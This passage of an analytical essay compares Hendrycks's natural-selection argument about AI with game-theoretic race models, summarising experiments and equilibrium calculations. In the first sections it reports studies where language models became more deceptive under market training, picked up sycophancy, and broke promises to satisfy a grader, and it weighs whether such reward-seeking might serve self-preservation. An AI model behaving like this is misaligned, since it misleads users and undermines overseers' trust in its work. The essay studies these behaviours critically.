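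Hendrycks had already answered a version of the objection in the appendix to the Natural Selection paper. He argues a developer that must keep up with rivals isn't free to breed whatever AI it likes. It selects what competition rewards, so its choices are themselves natural selection. His best historical example is the move from rule-based programs, which people could inspect, to deep learning systems, which even their makers struggle to understand. The move happened because deep learning worked better, though hardly anyone wanted AI to be opaque.

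The reply shows that competition limits what developers can choose, but not that it rewards selfishness. Dog breeders also compete, and they do so by producing the puppies that buyers want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) goes further, arguing that because people select AI for its usefulness, it should become submissive and sycophantic, which Heylighen calls the opposite of selfish. He sees the main danger in chatbots that encourage people's delusions.

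But Hendrycks also predicts sycophancy. He counts it among the harmful traits that help an AI spread, since people keep using a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. Both expect the same behaviour but disagree about where it leads. Researchers can test the difference between pleasing people and serving them.

### What competition rewards in practice

The most direct test of market pressure is El and Zou's October 2025 experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people read two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and used another AI model to check the results for dishonest or harmful content.

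Their headline result is that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With one method, simulated customers preferred the trained Llama's pitches 56.3% of the time, and deceptive pitches became 5.7% more common. With the other, which also taught the model to predict customers' comments, customers preferred its pitches 55.9% of the time, and deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total. This is the 14.0% increase, equal to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

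Other effects were larger. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% as the posts gained 7.5 points in head-to-head contests. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% as its posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won barely any more customers, so some of the dishonesty may be a side effect of the training and bring no competitive advantage.

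Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training made the descriptions more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. This doesn't show that people preferred the dishonest descriptions in particular.

On balance, the experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can select for deception, but it doesn't show selection for self-propagation. The models didn't copy themselves or try to stay in use, and El and Zou decided which text to train on. A deceptive pitch spread because simulated customers preferred it, and the model gained nothing from the sale.

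Bad traits can also spread when nobody rewards them directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation for reinforcement learning, where each update makes some answers more likely and others less likely. They then trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Following suggestions had often earned a reward during training, so sycophancy spread along with correctness. The Price equation closely predicted the change.

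Developers can use the same mathematics to remove a habit. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers predicted how its behaviours would change in reinforcement learning from how common each was beforehand and how much the reward favoured it. They used such predictions to suppress habits such as formulaic answers and unnecessary formatting. This is domestication as Boudry and Friederich describe it, but unnecessary formatting is easy to see. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that some less visible shortcuts spread through further training or become harder to remove once a model has learned them.

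A model that works out what its grader rewards is a harder case. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies tasks that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

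A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues say this is because satisfying the grader works in almost any training task, whereas most other tricks work only in some.

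A simple mathematical model in the blog post *Physics of RL* leads to the same expectation. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it comes to dominate even if it was rare at the start. Developers who train an AI on more kinds of task to make it more useful may therefore also make it more likely to seek reward from its grader.

The o3 results complicate the domestication argument. Boudry and Friederich had objected that an AI would need to be selfish before it had a reason to deceive its breeders, and that developers would probably notice selfishness building up over generations. But the o3 results show a worrying trait growing without any initial selfishness. The trait is also hard to breed out, because a model that seeks reward behaves identically to one that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the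 developers want.

But reward-seeking is not the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, which would make it an extreme case of Heylighen's sycophant. It might instead seek approval so that nobody modifies or replaces it, which would be much closer to Hendrycks's selfish AI. The test used by Højmark and colleagues cannot distinguish between these motives.

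## How does this differ from earlier game-theoretic models of an AI race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published ten years before the Overview, uses a few lines of algebra to model the conflict between speed and safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model leaves out almost everything in the Overview's stories, including the weapons, the customers and the behaviour of the AI itself, but it can be used to calculate exactly how much safety a team can maintain while competing.

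### How much safety the leader can afford

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's s is the probability that the AI works. If it fails, there is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the winner. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

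Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the rival expects (1 − e)s. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what it expects to get. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the rival to overtake, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

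With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Only the fear of losing differs between the two cases. Enmity measures how bad defeat is relative to extinction, the same comparison that determined the outcome in the earlier example of leaders who accept a 10% risk. If extinction is four times as bad as defeat, enmity is 0.25, and the risk falls to 20%.

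The formula also seems to imply that a country can reduce the risk by widening its lead, for instance by denying its rivals advanced chips, if enmity stays the same. But such a policy may well increase enmity too, and if the gap and the enmity both double, the risk doesn't change. Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical of leads, and warn that technological superiority doesn't guarantee national security.

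### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. For μ = 2, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
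|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is in a close race has a reason to cut its safety sharply, but without that information it can only prepare for an average race. When skill matters little and enmity is low, however, it is safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

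More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams into joint projects and favouring research methods in which recklessness gains little. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to test another remedy, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. This lowers the effective enmity by making losing matter less. If developers valued the donations as much as their own profits, a promise to give away half would reduce the risk in the example above from 80% to 60%. However, a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to break its promise.

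### A race with many rounds

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, and developers choose to play SAFE or UNSAFE in each one. An UNSAFE move costs nothing and is v times as fast as a SAFE one. Developers earn a little in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. If it plays UNSAFE only some of the time, the probability is proportionally lower.

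Developers in this model copy whichever strategies earn the most. If the prize is large and close, earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers get half the prize each, or B/2. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish v times sooner, so each earns (1 − p)vB/2 over the same period. Two safe developers therefore earn more than two unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/v.

For safe play to spread, it must also do well when opponents are a mixture of both types. A safe developer gets nothing from the prize against an unsafe one, which earns (1 − p)vB. If half of all opponents are safe, playing SAFE pays better only if

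B/2 > (1 − p)(vB + vB/2), or equivalently p > 1 − 1/(3v).

When UNSAFE moves are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. The collective action problem occurs between them, where all developers would be better off playing SAFE but UNSAFE play spreads. Above 78%, self-interest is enough to make developers play SAFE. Below 33%, Han and colleagues think safety rules would do harm by slowing innovation. Adding competitors widens the middle range, so regulation is needed in more cases. If the prize is far away, SAFE play usually spreads by itself, and in some cases Han and colleagues would even encourage more risk-taking.

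That advice depends on whose losses the model counts. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. In another version, competitors share the setback, but people outside the race still lose nothing. A 30% risk of bankrupting a company and a 30% risk of killing everyone would therefore both fall in the zone where they advise against regulation, though the second clearly shouldn't.

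Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) that developers play UNSAFE less often when a few of them compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Regulators might then achieve a lot by concentrating on the companies with the most competitors.

### How people and language models play it

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which people played a two-person version of the race for money, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran a company and competed against one other. A SAFE move advanced the company one step, while an UNSAFE move advanced it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending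 after the fifth and each later round.

The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with its share of UNSAFE moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people played UNSAFE about 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added later. The opponent's last move mattered more, with the odds of playing UNSAFE about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played it.

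The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. In a simple statistical model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play UNSAFE. In a more detailed model, they were more likely to play SAFE after a round in which both players had done so, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han planned none of these analyses in advance, so even the stronger finding about copying needs to be confirmed by another experiment.

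For *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the game in August. Over the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE 33% of the time. People also varied much more than the models in how they played. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three, all mostly safe.

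If companies let AI systems set their strategy, the course of a race could therefore depend on which models they use. But it's unclear how well these models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time.

### Is a race a trap with only one outcome?

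A race can have more than one equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the Overview's comparison with climate change, there is only one, because each factory gains by polluting whatever the others do. But suppose that players in the experiment's game either always play SAFE or always play UNSAFE, and the maximum risk of a setback is 60%. Two safe players expect 59 points each, and either would expect only 48.6 after switching to UNSAFE. Two unsafe players expect 27.2 each, and either would expect only 5.4 after switching to SAFE. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria.

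Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that mutual SAFE play and mutual UNSAFE play are both equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 51.5% and 92.1%. Below that range only mutual UNSAFE play is stable, and above it only mutual SAFE play is. These thresholds apply to a loss that falls on the winner alone, so we can't infer from them how large a risk of a shared catastrophe would make companies careful.

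They also depend on a very short list of strategies. A player who plays UNSAFE once and then copies the opponent's last move will beat an always-safe player by half a step, at little risk. If such strategies are allowed, always playing SAFE is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels in the experiment. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria involve constant UNSAFE play. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start with SAFE and then copy the opponent. Two players who do this never play UNSAFE, because each would respond to an UNSAFE move with an UNSAFE move.

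In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a disaster that would harm both competitors. They wrote in September, after Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. They ask when profit-seeking firms would pace the frontier without government intervention.

In their model, two firms continuously choose a speed of AI development from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm is pacing when it keeps level with safety knowledge.

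In the simplest version, the risk is a constant λ per unit of time. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this, the two firms do better if both race, and permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps growing at full speed. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds that amount. When λ is between these two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

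With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed of AI development, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of that speed, the levels fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing possible at much lower levels of danger because firms have less growth to give up.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that can keep changing course can also use it to catch and punish cheating. Real AI companies make new decisions every month, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for them.

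If a race can have two stable outcomes, the Overview's pessimism is right for some races and too strong for others. Firms that think the danger is small will race unless an outside rule or better evidence of danger stops them. If firms take the danger seriously, distrust may still keep them from slowing down, and reliable information about rivals could be enough to remove it. Anthropic's six-week delay is the kind of first move that pacing requires. But the leader in the model slows down because it expects its rival to stop after catching up, and it is too early to know whether Anthropic's rivals would. The model also assumes that both firms know λ, whereas real companies disagree about it.

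### What the two approaches leave out

Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "classic game-theoretic dilemmas" and cite the political scientist Robert Jervis on the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. But neither the Overview nor the Natural Selection paper cites Armstrong and colleagues or develops its own race model.

| | Race models | The Overview and the Natural Selection paper |
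|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Developers | States, companies and eventually AIs |
| What they choose | How much safety to give up for speed | When to deploy AI and how much control to give it |
| How the process ends | Usually with a winner or a disaster | Possibly with a disaster or a gradual loss of control, but with no finishing line |
| Who wins | The fastest developer, if its AI is safe | Possibly the AIs |
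| What researchers can calculate | The risk, and when restraint is stable, under assumed payoffs | How selection changes a trait, but not the chance of catastrophe |
| Main remedies | Less enmity, fewer teams, regulation in the right conditions | Regulation, human oversight, international agreements, public control |

The second row shows the most important difference. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with complete safety has solved the problem, because its AI works and nobody suffers a disaster. The model leaves out the Overview's second bad outcome, in which AI works well and people gradually hand everything over to it. To include it, a model would need a separate choice about how many decisions to give to machines, and an estimate of how hard it would be to take those decisions back.

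But the Overview gives little help with questions that the models can at least make precise, such as whether one more competitor matters or whether a leader can slow down without being overtaken. The models also support some of the Overview's remedies. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, if every team obeyed a legal minimum safety level of 0.8, the risk would be at most 20%, however much the teams feared losing. Their proposal to merge teams also resembles the Overview's idea of a joint international project.

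### Does talk of a race make one more likely?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race can be harmful. People who believe they are in a race for supremacy may cut corners on safety, and states may come to see one another as enemies, even if there was no serious race to begin with. Because of this warning, Bova and colleagues write "competition" instead of "race" wherever they can. Han and colleagues list race rhetoric among the influences that their model omits.

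The models with two equilibria help to explain the worry. If each firm holds back only as long as it expects the other to do the same, a widespread belief that everyone is racing can be enough to start a race, even if that belief is false.

The warning applies only partly to the Overview. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "race" to argue that nobody should take part, and they call for cooperation. Leaders who accept their argument would have less reason to seek supremacy. The danger is that they sometimes sound certain about how everyone else will act. They recount that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later restructured to raise money, and that some of its safety-focused staff left to found Anthropic, which then decided that it too had to sell products. They conclude that such people's values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". A company that believes this of its rivals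 has little reason to slow down first.

Avoiding the word "race" altogether would also have a drawback, since it is hard to organise a response to competitive pressure without describing it. It would be more accurate, and probably safer, to say that competition makes restraint difficult and to state the conditions under which restraint can last.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks returned to rivalry between states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue against a crash American programme to build superintelligence, because rivals would not wait for the United States to gain permanent dominance. China might sabotage the project first, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

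*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Knowing this should deter each state from trying. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening each country's own economy and military, so states would still compete, but not in ways that provoke an attack.

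The Overview relied mainly on rules and agreements to restrain states, but here what restrains them is the threat of an attack on their data centres. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also keep to a safe pace partly because cheating would bring a response, but their rivals would only resume racing, whereas an attack on a data centre could start a war.

The main objection is that states may not be able to tell when to carry out the threat. A nuclear missile launch is a distinct event that satellites can detect, but AI progress is gradual, much of it happens in software, and a laboratory can conceal its best models. A state may act too late if it waits for clear proof, or attack a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that the system needs maintenance, and suggest that states agree in advance on which projects are unacceptable, make projects easier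 to inspect, and build data centres far from cities.

Those measures would help, but they require much of the trust and verification that an agreement to slow down would need. The proposal could also increase the risk of war by mistake, which the Overview warns about. If a state believes it has only weeks to stop a rival's superintelligence, it will be under pressure to act on an uncertain warning, as Petrov was in 1983.
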